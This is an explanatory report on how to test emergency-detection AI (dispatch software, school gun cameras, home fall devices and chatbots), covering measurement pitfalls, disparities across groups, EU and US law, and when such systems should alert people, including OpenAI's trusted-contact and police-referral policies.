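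The district promised annual retraining and clearer instructions for alerts outside school hours. Training may help, but it relies on people remembering the procedure when they think someone has a gun. A more reliable change would be to withhold the alert from everyone else until a reviewer confirms it, or at least to send any cancellation to everyone who received the alert. Waiting for confirmation would delay the response to a real gun, by about two minutes in this case.

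Maryland's Inspector General for Education later found that Allen's hand movement, not the bag of chips, had triggered the alert, according to The Baltimore Banner. The inspector found no evidence of bias and recommended more training. One false alert is not enough to show whether the system makes more mistakes about some groups of students than others.

#### Why armed police raise the cost of a false alarm

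An ambulance crew can discover a false alarm by examining the patient, which rarely does harm. Police who expect a gun have to confront the person to find out whether the alarm is false. They may have only a second to judge whether the person is reaching for a weapon or a phone, and they could kill the person by mistake.

The harm from a false alarm (H) is therefore much larger when armed police respond than when an ambulance does. The benefit of acting on a real alert (B) may also be large if police prevent a shooting. But not everyone who brings a gun to school is about to fire it, and police may arrive too late to stop someone who is. Unless B grows as much as H, police need stronger evidence than an ambulance service does before responding.

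The system's alerts are unlikely to provide that evidence by themselves. In a hypothetical school district, cameras might detect one real gun in five years and raise one false alert a week. Only one alert in 261 would be real. If human reviewers confirmed the real one and cancelled 99% of the others, the police would receive three or four alerts in five years, one of them real. If a principal also passed on the cancelled alerts, the police would receive all 261.

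## How should such systems be tested, and for whom do they fail?

A system can do well in a test and still miss many real emergencies. The test may have left out difficult calls, or nobody may have looked for emergencies that raised no alarm. A system can also work well on average but badly for some groups of people. Researchers know little about such groups, even where human dispatchers make the decisions. But callers with limited English seem to get help later, and speech recognition makes more mistakes with some speakers than with others. From December 2027, EU law will require developers of emergency triage systems to deal with these risks.

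### Four measurement traps

#### Excluding the hard cases

Suppose a dispatch centre receives 100 calls about cardiac arrests. In 80 of them, the caller is beside the patient and speaks the dispatcher's language, and dispatchers recognise 68 arrests (85%). In the other 20, the caller is elsewhere, hangs up or can't make themselves understood, and dispatchers recognise only eight. The overall rate is 76%, but a study that excludes the 20 hard calls will report 85%.

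*Swedish dispatchers' compliance with the American Heart Association performance goals* reports that dispatchers recognised 79% of all 936 cardiac arrests, but 85% of the 760 that the researchers classed as recognisable. The researchers had excluded 97 calls in which someone was already giving CPR and 79 with an obstacle, such as an absent caller or a language barrier. The published totals are consistent with counting all 97 as recognised and all 79 as missed. If so, excluding only the 97 would have given 77%, and excluding the 79 harder calls as well added about eight percentage points. The American Heart Association asks centres to report both rates, which at least lets readers see the gap.

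#### Checking only the alarms

If a system raises 100 alarms and 60 are real, its positive predictive value is 60%. Following up the alarms can't measure its sensitivity, because that also depends on how many emergencies it missed. If it missed 15, its sensitivity is 80%, but if it missed 150, its sensitivity is 29%.

Viereck and colleagues had to leave several studies out of their review because they had no data on the arrests that dispatchers missed. Those studies reported how many of the calls coded as cardiac arrests were real arrests, and called this "recognition". Perera and colleagues, whose sample also lacked data on missed arrests, proposed examining them next.

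#### Counting late recognition as success

Two systems might each detect 80 of 100 cardiac arrests, with one detecting 60 in the first 90 seconds and the other only 20. They have the same sensitivity, but the slower one leaves 40 more patients without compressions during the minutes when compressions matter most. In the Swedish calls, dispatchers recognised 85% of the recognisable arrests but only about 35% within 90 seconds. The 35% is approximate because 117 calls had no recorded time and the count doesn't quite fit the reported median.

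Software can also get credit for a cardiac arrest that it detected from the dispatcher's own CPR instructions, as may have happened in Copenhagen. A fairer test would count only detections that come within a time limit and before the dispatcher acts.

#### Testing on written cases

Suppose a chatbot recognises 95 of 100 emergencies when each message contains every relevant fact. Among 100 real users with the same emergencies, perhaps only 70 mention the decisive symptom. If the chatbot recognises 95% of those cases and 20% of the others, it will catch about 73. If a fifth of those 73 people then ignore its advice, about 58 will get help. The required answer format can also change the result.

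*Benchmarking speech-to-text robustness in noisy emergency medical dialogues* (Moser, Stanic and Sariyar, 2025) tested six German speech recognition systems on 99 computer-voiced dialogues with recorded background noise. Noise from crowded indoor spaces impaired recognition most. The test is useful for comparing systems, but its voices used native German profiles and didn't simulate panic, so it doesn't measure how well the systems handle frightened callers or foreign accents. Its separate measure of medical errors covered diagnoses, procedures and drugs but deliberately excluded everyday phrases such as "no pulse", which dispatchers depend on.

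Systems can perform much worse on real calls than in the laboratory. *TRIDENT* (2025), a proposal for handling Caribbean emergency calls, cites research in which software correctly identified speakers' emotions 63% of the time in the laboratory but 45.6% in real emergency calls.

### Finding the emergencies a system missed

To find missed emergencies, researchers have to start from the patients who turned out to be ill and trace them back to the call. This usually means linking records from different organisations.

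| Record | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Call recording and software log | What the caller said, and the software's estimate at each moment, including in calls without an alert |
| Dispatch record | The dispatcher's code, the response and the times |
| Ambulance record or cardiac arrest registry | What the crew found |
| Hospital record | Diagnoses that the crew couldn't make, such as a stroke or sepsis |
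| Death register | People who died without an ambulance, or after being told to wait |

*Predictors of recognition of out of hospital cardiac arrest* combined ambulance and hospital data for 39,136 dispatches that ended at one English hospital, and found 184 cardiac arrests, including those that dispatchers had coded as something else. It would have needed further records to find patients who died at the scene.

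Listening to a random sample of calls is a poor way to find missed cardiac arrests. The Copenhagen software missed about 167 arrests among the roughly 164,000 calls it didn't flag, so someone who reviewed 1,000 of those calls would expect to find about one.

Chatbots are harder to check because the developer has a record of the conversation, but the user's medical outcome is in a hospital's records. The developer can't tell from its logs whether a user who asked about chest pain died that night or lost interest. It could ask some users for permission to link their conversations to their medical records.

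Even perfect linkage would leave out emergencies that nobody reported. In *Impact of Primary Spoken Language as a Social Determinant of Health*, a pilot survey, nearly three-quarters of Spanish-speaking respondents expected some problem with calling 911. They mentioned language, immigration status, cost and fear of doing something wrong.

### Who gets slower or worse help from dispatchers

Little research has examined whether cardiac arrest is recognised equally well across social groups. In their 2024 review of 62 studies, Juul Grabmayr and colleagues found only one that examined social disparities in recognition, though they did find some on language barriers. They called for research on ethnicity, sex, age and rural areas.

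#### Callers with limited English

The most detailed figures come from Los Angeles, which changed its dispatch protocol in December 2014. *Comparison of Emergency Medical Dispatch Systems for Performance of Telecommunicator-Assisted Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* (Sanko, Feng and colleagues, 2021) compares three months of cardiac arrest calls before the change with three months after it.

| | Old protocol, fluent | Old protocol, limited English | New protocol, fluent | New protocol, limited English |
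|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | 263 | 26 | 273 | 35 |
| Arrest recognised | 73% | 73% | 78% | 91% |
| Median time to recognition | 104 s | 175 s | 70 s | 102 s |
| Telephone CPR given | 50% | 27% | 60% | 63% |

Under the old protocol, callers with limited English waited over a minute longer than other callers and were about half as likely to give telephone CPR. Measuring only the share of arrests recognised would have missed these differences, because that share was similar for both groups.

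The new protocol had fewer questions, skipped any that the caller had already answered, and treated vague answers about breathing as a possible sign of agonal breathing. Dispatchers used interpreters about as often as before, so interpreters don't explain the better result. The 91% is only 30 arrests out of 33, and other changes in the city may have contributed to the improvement. Because the sample contained only confirmed arrests, it can't show how many more false alarms the new protocol caused.

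Part of the delay comes before the dispatcher asks any medical question. Dispatchers had trouble identifying the address in about 40% of calls from people with limited English, compared with 10% of other calls. *Experiences, challenges, and best practices of dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation* reports that a language barrier adds 15 seconds to the time needed to get an address. Callers with limited English made up 10% of the Los Angeles sample, although 19% of residents have limited English. Some residents with limited English may have asked a relative or neighbour to call, or not called at all.

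#### Poorer areas

In Tainan, Taiwan, dispatchers recognised cardiac arrests more slowly in poor districts. Tzeng, Lu and Lin (2021), in *Community Socioeconomic Status and Dispatcher-Assisted Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, grouped 2,928 arrests by the land value of the district. Recognition took an average of 64 seconds in the poorest districts and 44 in the richest. Dispatchers recognised 31% of arrests in the poorest districts and 38% in the richest, but that difference could be due to chance. The review by Juul Grabmayr and colleagues cites this study as evidence of lower recognition in poor areas, although the delay is the clearer finding. However, the average time for the poorest districts comes from only 77 recognised arrests, so a few very slow calls could have raised it.

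Even if dispatchers recognized cardiac arrests at the same rate everywhere, they would miss more in poor areas, because more happen there. In Western Australia, *Where you live matters* found 194 arrests a year per 100,000 adults in the most disadvantaged fifth of areas and 73 in the least disadvantaged. If dispatchers missed 21% everywhere, they would miss about 41 arrests per 100,000 adults in the most disadvantaged areas and 15 in the least.

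Faster recognition would close only a small part of the gap in survival between deprived and other areas. *A Moderated Mediation Analysis of Timely EMS Activation and Bystander CPR*, which used a national registry, attributes about 8% of that gap to delays in recognising the emergency and calling for help.

#### Women and children

The evidence is mixed on whether dispatchers miss cardiac arrest more often in women. The English study found that they did. In the Swedish calls, the published counts give recognition rates of 84% for women and 85% for men, a difference that could easily be chance. Women may also be worse off later in the emergency. *Underuse of bystander defibrillation on females during out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* found that bystanders in New Zealand gave CPR to women and men equally often but used a defibrillator on 1.9% of women and 5.4% of men.

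Juul Grabmayr and colleagues cite a South Korean study of 2,754 patients under 19, which found that the younger the child was, the less likely dispatchers were to recognise a cardiac arrest. They also cite a UK comparison of two protocols, which worked about equally well for children. Dispatchers there often coded the arrests they missed as an unconscious child with breathing difficulties. There are signs of improvement. *Temporal trends in neurologically intact survival after paediatric bystander-witnessed out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* reports that the share of children's arrests in which dispatchers gave CPR instructions rose from 35% to 46%.

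Cardiac arrests in children are so rare that they barely affect a dispatch system's average recognition rate. Crews in Tainan assessed 5,201 arrests in two years, and only 28 of the patients were under 18. If dispatchers recognised 80% of the adult arrests and none of the children's, their overall rate would still be 79.6%.

### Speech recognition and accents

Software that works from a transcript can add inequalities of its own. In *Decoding disparities*, Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues (2024) tested speech recognition on 860 remarks by five Black and five White patients, recorded during home nursing visits in New York. The most accurate system, one of Amazon's, had a median word error rate of 33% for White patients and 50% for Black patients. OpenAI's Whisper was similarly inaccurate for both groups, at 72% and 75% respectively. Ten people are too few to represent two populations, but Zolnoori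 and colleagues cite earlier research that found nearly twice as many errors for African American speakers.

The same Amazon system did worst on short remarks, with an average error rate of 86% on those of under five words and 37% on those of more than 11. The difference arose mainly because the system attributed short remarks to the wrong speaker. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, a review, describes tests in which Google and Amazon systems got sounds such as "mm-hm" and "uh-uh" wrong more than 90% of the time. In an emergency call, the caller may answer the question about breathing with only one of those sounds.

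Training a speech recognition model on the dialect callers speak helps, though it may not be enough. *TRIDENT* cites research in which training on Jamaican Patois cut a model's word error rate from 89% to 30%, still far above the rate of less than 5% for standard English. The training used broadcast speech, and *TRIDENT* warns that callers under stress may slip into a stronger dialect than broadcasters use.

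Newer speech models should make fewer errors overall, but that wouldn't show that the gap between groups has closed. None of this research measured how often a transcription error leads to a missed emergency. Developers could find out by reporting missed emergencies separately for each language and accent, which Seattle has not done despite an internal warning about bias. Lee and colleagues found that studies of AI in dispatch often don't report who the callers were or which languages they spoke.

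Testing each group separately takes a lot of data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in sensitivity from 80% to 70%, researchers need about 290 cardiac arrests in each group. Sanko and colleagues found 61 eligible arrests reported by callers with limited English in six months, so a city as large as Los Angeles would need more than two years to record enough, and smaller centres would have to pool their calls.

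### From past recordings to everyday use

Most AI for emergency care never gets past early testing. *Use of artificial intelligence in the out-of-hospital care settings* (Miles, Brady and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 236 publications. Fewer than 15% described a system in working use, and fewer than 5% described sustained use with an evaluation. A sensible testing sequence has four stages, and a system should move to the next only after meeting targets set in advance.

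#### Past data

Developers can begin with recorded calls, which puts no patient at risk. The recordings should include the hard calls, and some should come from at least one centre whose calls the developer did not use for training. The software should process each recording as if it were live, so that researchers can stop timing when the dispatcher first mentions CPR. Tests on recordings can rule out a bad system, but they can't show that a system will help in practice.

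#### Silent running

Next, the software analyses live calls without showing anyone its results. This reveals problems that don't appear in tests on recordings, such as Copenhagen's servers being too small for the number of calls. It also shows how many alerts dispatchers would get in a shift and how many would arrive before they had recognised the cardiac arrest themselves. Copenhagen's software processed about 70 arrests a month, so four months would provide about 280.

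Silent running raises an ethical problem because the software will sometimes detect a cardiac arrest that the dispatcher misses, and nobody will act on it. This is acceptable for a limited time, since nobody yet knows whether the alerts do more good than harm. It becomes harder to defend if the results are clearly good and the centre keeps postponing the trial.

#### A randomised trial

A trial has to measure what people do with the system. For dispatch software, this means measuring whether and when the caller starts compressions, and how many ambulances go to people who don't need them. For a chatbot, it means measuring whether users seek the right care.

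Because Blomberg and colleagues randomised only flagged calls, their trial couldn't test whether dispatchers are falsely reassured when no alert appears. A centre could test this by turning the whole system on or off for randomly chosen shifts and comparing recognition across all arrests, flagged or not. This would take longer, because detecting a rise in recognition from 77.5% to 82.5% would require about 2,000 arrests, or nearly two and a half years of Copenhagen's calls. It would need somewhat more if results vary from shift to shift.

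Survival is the outcome that matters most, but few trials could be large enough to detect a change in it. Detecting an increase from 10% to 11% would take nearly 30,000 cardiac arrests, or about 35 years of calls in Copenhagen. Most trials will have to measure earlier steps instead, such as the time to the first chest compression, which good evidence links to survival.

#### Continuing audit and a rule for switching off

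A system that passed its trial can still get worse. Lee and colleagues point out that protocols, vocabulary and the mix of patients change over time, and they recommend regular recalibration and a record of each software version. They also want services to record what the AI recommended, what the dispatcher decided and when the two differed.

An audit needs a rule for when to switch the system off, and the rule should be written before the system goes live. Suppose the software detected 85% of cardiac arrests in its trial. The centre could check every 100 confirmed arrests, which would take Copenhagen about six weeks, and switch the software off if it had detected fewer than 77. If the software's sensitivity were still 85%, a check would switch it off by chance about 1% of the time. If its sensitivity had fallen to 70%, a single check would switch it off about 92% of the time.

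This rule would not protect small groups. A centre might see only one or two children in 100 cardiac arrests, so it should investigate every missed arrest in a child individually. The centre also needs a limit on false alarms, and dispatchers who can still do the job when the software is off. Someone other than the supplier should make the decision, because the supplier has a reason to wait for another month of data.

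### What the law requires

#### The European Union

Annex III of the EU's AI Act lists these systems as high-risk, including AI that evaluates and classifies emergency calls, AI that dispatches emergency services or sets their priorities, and AI that triages emergency patients. The classification depends on the developer's intended purpose for the system, so a general chatbot may fall outside it even if people use it to decide whether to call an ambulance.

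The duties for these uses were due to apply from August 2026, but amendments adopted that summer postponed them to 2 December 2027 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). For AI in regulated products, which can include medical devices, the duties apply from August 2028. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendments mainly provide more time.

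The Act's duties resemble parts of the test sequence. Developers must test their systems against measures and thresholds set in advance, use representative data, look for bias, keep automatic logs and let a person override or stop the system. Services that use a system must monitor it, tell people when it helps make decisions about them, and suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk. The duty to suspend is a legal version of the switch-off rule, but each service still has to decide what evidence would trigger it. The Act doesn't require a randomised trial or proof that patients benefit.

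A duty in force since 2 August 2026 requires that people be able to tell when they are dealing with an AI system. It covers chatbots and AI voice agents, but probably not software that listens while a human dispatcher talks.

#### The United States

The US has no equivalent federal category for dispatch software, so regulation depends largely on whether a product is a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which generally include software intended to diagnose or treat disease. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software, but only if it is for health professionals, does not analyse medical images or signals, and lets the professional check the basis for each recommendation. In guidance revised in January 2026, the FDA cautions that someone making a time-critical decision may not have time for that check.

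A cardiac arrest alert that comes without an explanation would therefore be unlikely to qualify for the exemption, especially in a centre whose dispatchers have no clinical training. A smartwatch that analyses the wearer's pulse doesn't qualify, and neither does a chatbot that advises patients directly. But a product without the exemption is a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, so a company may try to avoid regulation by describing its chatbot as a source of general information.

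Since May 2025, a civil rights rule under the Affordable Care Act has required health organisations that receive federal funding to make reasonable efforts to identify and reduce discrimination by the decision support tools they use in patient care. The rule covers race, national origin, sex, age and disability. It applies to most hospitals, but whether it applies to a city's 911 centre depends on how the centre is organised and funded.

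## When should an AI system ask, act or hand over?

An AI system should ask a question when the answer could change what it does next and is worth the delay. In this section's invented case, a home device does best by asking one question, waiting ten seconds and calling a dispatcher if nobody answers. Deciding whom to tell is harder when the danger is suicide or violence, because a needless alert may expose something private or bring police to someone's door.

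### A procedure taken from dispatch

Good dispatch practice suggests five steps.

1. Ask for an action, not an opinion. Singapore's dispatchers recognised more arrests when callers put a hand on the patient's abdomen. A home device could ask someone to say their name and press a button, because "Are you all right?" invites a polite "yes" from people who aren't.
2. If it is still unclear whether someone is conscious or breathing normally, assume that they are in danger. Perera and colleagues describe this as presuming a cardiac arrest until there is proof otherwise, such as a patient who reacts to CPR.
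3. Start with whatever is cheap and easy to undo. A dispatcher can send an ambulance while still asking questions, and call it back later.
4. Keep checking. Someone who says they are fine after a fall may pass out ten minutes later.
5. Stop when there is good evidence that the danger has passed, and tell everyone who received the alert.

Assuming the worst makes sense when it is unclear whether someone is breathing or conscious, because a mistake can kill within minutes. A chatbot that applied the same rule to every doubt would send far too many people to hospital.

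Silence is also hard for a chatbot to interpret. If a home device has just detected a fall and nobody answers, the silence is evidence of danger. But people often stop replying to chatbots, usually because they have read enough. This is a problem for conditional advice, where the urgent step depends on something the patient has to check or report. Fraile Navarro and colleagues found such advice in 60% of free-text answers. A chatbot should therefore give the urgent instruction before asking questions, so that someone who stops reading has already seen it.

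### A fall at home

Joan is 79 and lives alone. A device in her hallway picks up a thud, followed by irregular breathing. She may be in cardiac arrest, or she may have broken her hip. She may also have dropped a suitcase and be out of breath from carrying it.

Suppose that of 1,000 such events, 20 are cardiac arrests, 80 are other emergencies and 900 are harmless. Let one unit be the harm from a needless emergency call, including any ambulance journey. Suppose also that an immediate call has a benefit of 100 units in an arrest and 20 in another emergency.

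Suppose the device speaks to the person first, as it would to Joan. In 720 of the 900 harmless events, the person answers and cancels the alarm within ten seconds. Nobody in cardiac arrest answers. In the 80 other emergencies, 26 people ask for help, 50 say nothing and four wrongly say they are fine.

The wait loses about four units in each cardiac arrest. If the chance of survival falls by 7–10% a minute, a ten-second delay removes only 1–2% of the patient's original chance. But much of that chance will be gone before an ambulance arrives anyway, so the delay removes a larger share of the chance that the call could still save.

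The device could also message Joan's daughter, who lives in another town. Suppose she sees half of the messages, about five minutes late, and then calls an ambulance. Her call would come too late for a cardiac arrest but soon enough for the other emergencies. A needless message counts as a loss of a tenth of a unit.

| What the device does | Benefit in 20 arrests | Benefit in 80 other emergencies | Harm in 900 harmless events | Total |
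|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Messages the daughter only | 0 | 800 | 90 | 710 |
| Calls a dispatcher at once | 2,000 | 1,600 | 900 | 2,700 |
| Asks, waits ten seconds, then calls unless someone cancels | 1,920 | 1,520 | 180 | 3,260 |

Asking first prevents 720 needless calls. But it loses 80 units by delaying the response to the arrests, and another 80 because four people wrongly said they were fine.

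#### Why ten seconds and not twenty?

After ten seconds of silence, 250 of the 1,000 events remain unexplained. They include all 20 arrests, so the probability of an arrest has risen from 2% to 8%, and the probability of any emergency from 10% to 28%. Suppose another ten seconds would bring an answer in 60 of the 180 harmless events that remain. Waiting would save 60 units but lose 80 by delaying help for the arrests, so the device should call now.

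The device should skip the wait if a cardiac arrest already seems likely. If other emergencies still make up 8% of events, waiting ten seconds is no longer worthwhile once the probability of an arrest exceeds about 14%. A thud followed by a gasp every ten seconds might be enough to raise it above that level. The device should then call immediately and speak to Joan while the call connects.

These results depend heavily on how often the device is wrong. If harmless events were ten times as common, calling at once would do more harm than good, with a total of −5,400, but asking first would still have a positive total of 1,640. Waiting a second ten seconds would also become worthwhile, because it would prevent about 600 needless calls while adding the same 80 units of delay. This helps explain why Google's watch, which checks for a very rare event in people going about their day, waits 35 seconds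 before calling.

A mistaken cancellation can do more harm than the wait. If the device mistook a voice on the television for Joan's and cancelled the alarm during a cardiac arrest, the loss would be 96 units, more than the combined loss from delaying all 20 calls. A button is therefore a better way to cancel than a sound, although someone who has fallen may not be able to reach it. If Joan can speak but can't get up, the device shouldn't treat her answer as a cancellation.

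The device could also call the dispatcher and speak to Joan at the same time. If she cancels within ten seconds, no ambulance will have left, and the needless call might count as only a tenth of a unit. The total would be 3,268, almost the same as for asking first. The better choice would then depend on how busy the dispatch centre is, since a few seconds of a dispatcher's time matter more when other callers are waiting.

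### What should the device tell the dispatcher?

An automated call should give the address, what the device detected and when, and whether anyone has answered. It should also leave the line open so that the dispatcher can speak to Joan and listen to her breathing. Hearing gasping directly gives the dispatcher better evidence than hearing a computer voice report "irregular breathing".

As soon as the device makes the call, it should message a neighbour who has a key. Joan's daughter may know what medicines Joan takes, but someone next door could let the crew in and start chest compressions under the dispatcher's instructions. Joan can choose these people when she sets up the device, and decide what it may tell them.

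In the United States, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act bans automatically dialled and recorded-voice calls to 911 unless they are for an emergency. It doesn't specify how likely an emergency must be before a system may call, so the developer still has to choose a threshold.

### How OpenAI decides whom to alert

A chatbot that detects a risk of suicide has to decide whether to tell anyone else. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a staged response for adults, launched in May. A user nominates another adult, who has a week to accept. If automated monitoring later detects a serious concern about self-harm, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify this contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then review the case, ideally within an hour. If they agree it looks serious, the contact gets a short message that gives the general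 reason but no details of the chat.

The warning protects the user from secret reporting. According to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, staff review a conversation for this purpose only if the user has received the warning. The sample message to the contact says that the system may have misread the situation and that the contact isn't responsible for keeping the person safe.

An hour is too long if someone has already taken an overdose. OpenAI states that the feature is not an emergency service, and ChatGPT still directs people to crisis lines and emergency services, but the user has to contact them. OpenAI also notes that crisis line staff can't access a user's account, so a person in distress may have to explain everything again. A chatbot could help by offering a short summary for the user to read out or send.

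The feature does nothing for people who haven't set it up. For NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), a reporter and a colleague new to ChatGPT tried to learn about it. The sign-up process never mentioned it, and when they asked the chatbot, it at first suggested they were thinking of another app. The feature wasn't available in voice mode. OpenAI told NPR that adoption was good but gave no figures.

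Experts who spoke to NPR disagreed about how much the feature would help. Ursula Whiteside, who runs a suicide prevention charity, said that people in her focus groups wanted to choose a contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic, pointed out that people who are seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden to others, so they may be reluctant to name anyone. If both are right, the feature would mainly help people who already accept support.

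The automated monitoring matters more than the use of human reviewers suggests. NPR estimates that more than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT. If staff spent five minutes on each user, OpenAI would need about 500 reviewers on duty day and night. OpenAI describes its team as small, so software must rule out nearly all of these conversations before a person sees them. Reviewers can then prevent false alarms, but they can't catch cases the software missed.

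#### Teenagers

According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), parents can link their account to a teenager's and may receive an alert if the system and human reviewers detect acute distress, but they can't read the conversations. Windows Report's *ChatGPT for Teens* describes OpenAI's plan to involve the police in rare emergencies with younger users.

These alerts may not be reliable. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report that they did not reach parents when they should have. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) describes tests in which the advocacy group Common Sense Media found failures in five areas. A parent who expects an alert may be reassured when none comes, as a dispatcher might be when call-listening software raises no alarm.

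Google appears to be building similar alerts. In *Gemini prepares to let parents know when kids discuss self-harm*, Schenck (2026) reported in November that Google's Gemini chatbot filtered its responses to children but could not notify parents about a conversation.

### When should a chatbot company call the police?

OpenAI treats danger to others differently from danger to the user. In 2025, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* explained that the company did not refer self-harm cases to police, to respect users' privacy. Under its April 2026 policy, the company notifies police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to other people.

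The strongest argument for reporting more cases comes from a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in which eight people died. OpenAI's software had flagged the attacker's account in June 2025, and staff banned it but did not tell the police. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, from a law firm critical of the company, says that about a dozen employees reviewed the account and that some wanted to contact Canadian police. After the shooting, OpenAI found a second account, so the ban had not kept the attacker off ChatGPT.

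OpenAI's policy chief, O'Leary (2026), wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had seen no credible and imminent planning when it banned the account. The company has since loosened its criteria for referring accounts to police, so that a user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time. It would have referred the account under the new criteria.

That is a lower threshold, and one missed attacker can't show whether it is right. We would also need to know how many harmless people the new criteria would bring to police attention. OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no baseline for judging that number. OpenAI's first Community Safety Report, due in early 2027, would be much more useful if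 it included how many accounts staff reviewed, how many referrals police considered credible, and how many known attackers had used ChatGPT without being referred.

Needless referrals can do harm. Edelson reports that OpenAI warned of the distress that officers arriving unannounced could cause a young person. Police can also make a crisis more dangerous, particularly if they arrive armed and expect violence. OpenAI may not know the user's location, so police may not know where to go, and heise online's *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with* asked which police force OpenAI would contact.

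*Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026) argues that the law should require companies to report clear threats and that independent experts should decide the difficult cases. This would take the hardest decisions away from companies with a commercial interest in the outcome. But the experts would face the same trade-off between missed attackers and needless police visits, and would need to decide quickly.

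#### Would people stop confiding in chatbots?

People who fear that a chatbot will report them may tell it less, and the system would then detect fewer emergencies. Futurism collected angry reactions to OpenAI's police referrals, including a public defender's concern about confidentiality for lawyers, but we can't tell from these reactions how many people changed what they typed.

An invented example shows how many users alerts would have to drive away before a chatbot helped fewer people overall. Suppose 1,000 people in danger would confide in the chatbot. Its advice alone would help 100 of them, and alerting other people would help another 100. If the alerts drove away a fifth of these users, the chatbot would still help 160 people, compared with 100 without alerts. It would help fewer people than it would without alerts only if they drove away more than half.

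The example leaves out the users who were never in danger but lost some privacy, and anyone harmed by an unwanted police visit. It also treats all alerts alike, although a message to a friend the user chose is likely to drive away fewer people than a call to the police. This difference supports OpenAI's decision to let users choose a contact to be alerted about self-harm and to reserve police referrals for danger to others. Under that policy, however, a person who is about to die and has named no contact may get no help beyond the chatbot's advice.

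### Where the comparison with dispatch breaks down

Unlike a dispatcher, Joan's device has no caller at the scene to help her. The benefit of 100 units may therefore be too high for people who live alone and have no neighbour to alert.

AI systems also repeat their mistakes. If two dispatchers each miss 20% of cardiac arrests and their errors are independent, there is a 4% chance that both will miss an arrest when the caller hangs up and tries again. In practice their errors aren't independent, because some calls are hard for everyone, but a second person may still notice something new. Someone who gives the same AI model the same facts again is more likely to get the same mistake, and so is everyone else who describes the emergency that way.

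A shared error can also overwhelm emergency services. Suppose a software update caused a million home devices to register one extra false event a week each. If nobody answered the device in a fifth of these events, dispatch centres would receive almost 29,000 extra calls a day. By comparison, the Copenhagen service received fewer than 500 calls a day during its AI trial.

Developers can reduce this risk by releasing each update to a small share of devices first. They could also send calls through their own staffed centre when call numbers suddenly rise, as some carmakers do with eCalls. They shouldn't simply block calls above a limit, because an earthquake or a heatwave could cause a surge in real emergencies.

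In other ways, software has an advantage over dispatchers. It can ask the same question the same way every time, whereas Singapore's dispatchers used the hand-on-abdomen check in only half of their calls. It can also keep checking long after a dispatcher would have to take the next call. OpenAI is working on risks that become clear only over several messages or conversations, which a dispatcher handling a single call would have little chance to see.

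Software can also log every case, including those in which it raised no alarm. If someone traces what happened to the people whose emergencies it missed, a developer can correct a common mistake on every device at once. A dispatch centre has to retrain each dispatcher, and some will slip back into old habits.
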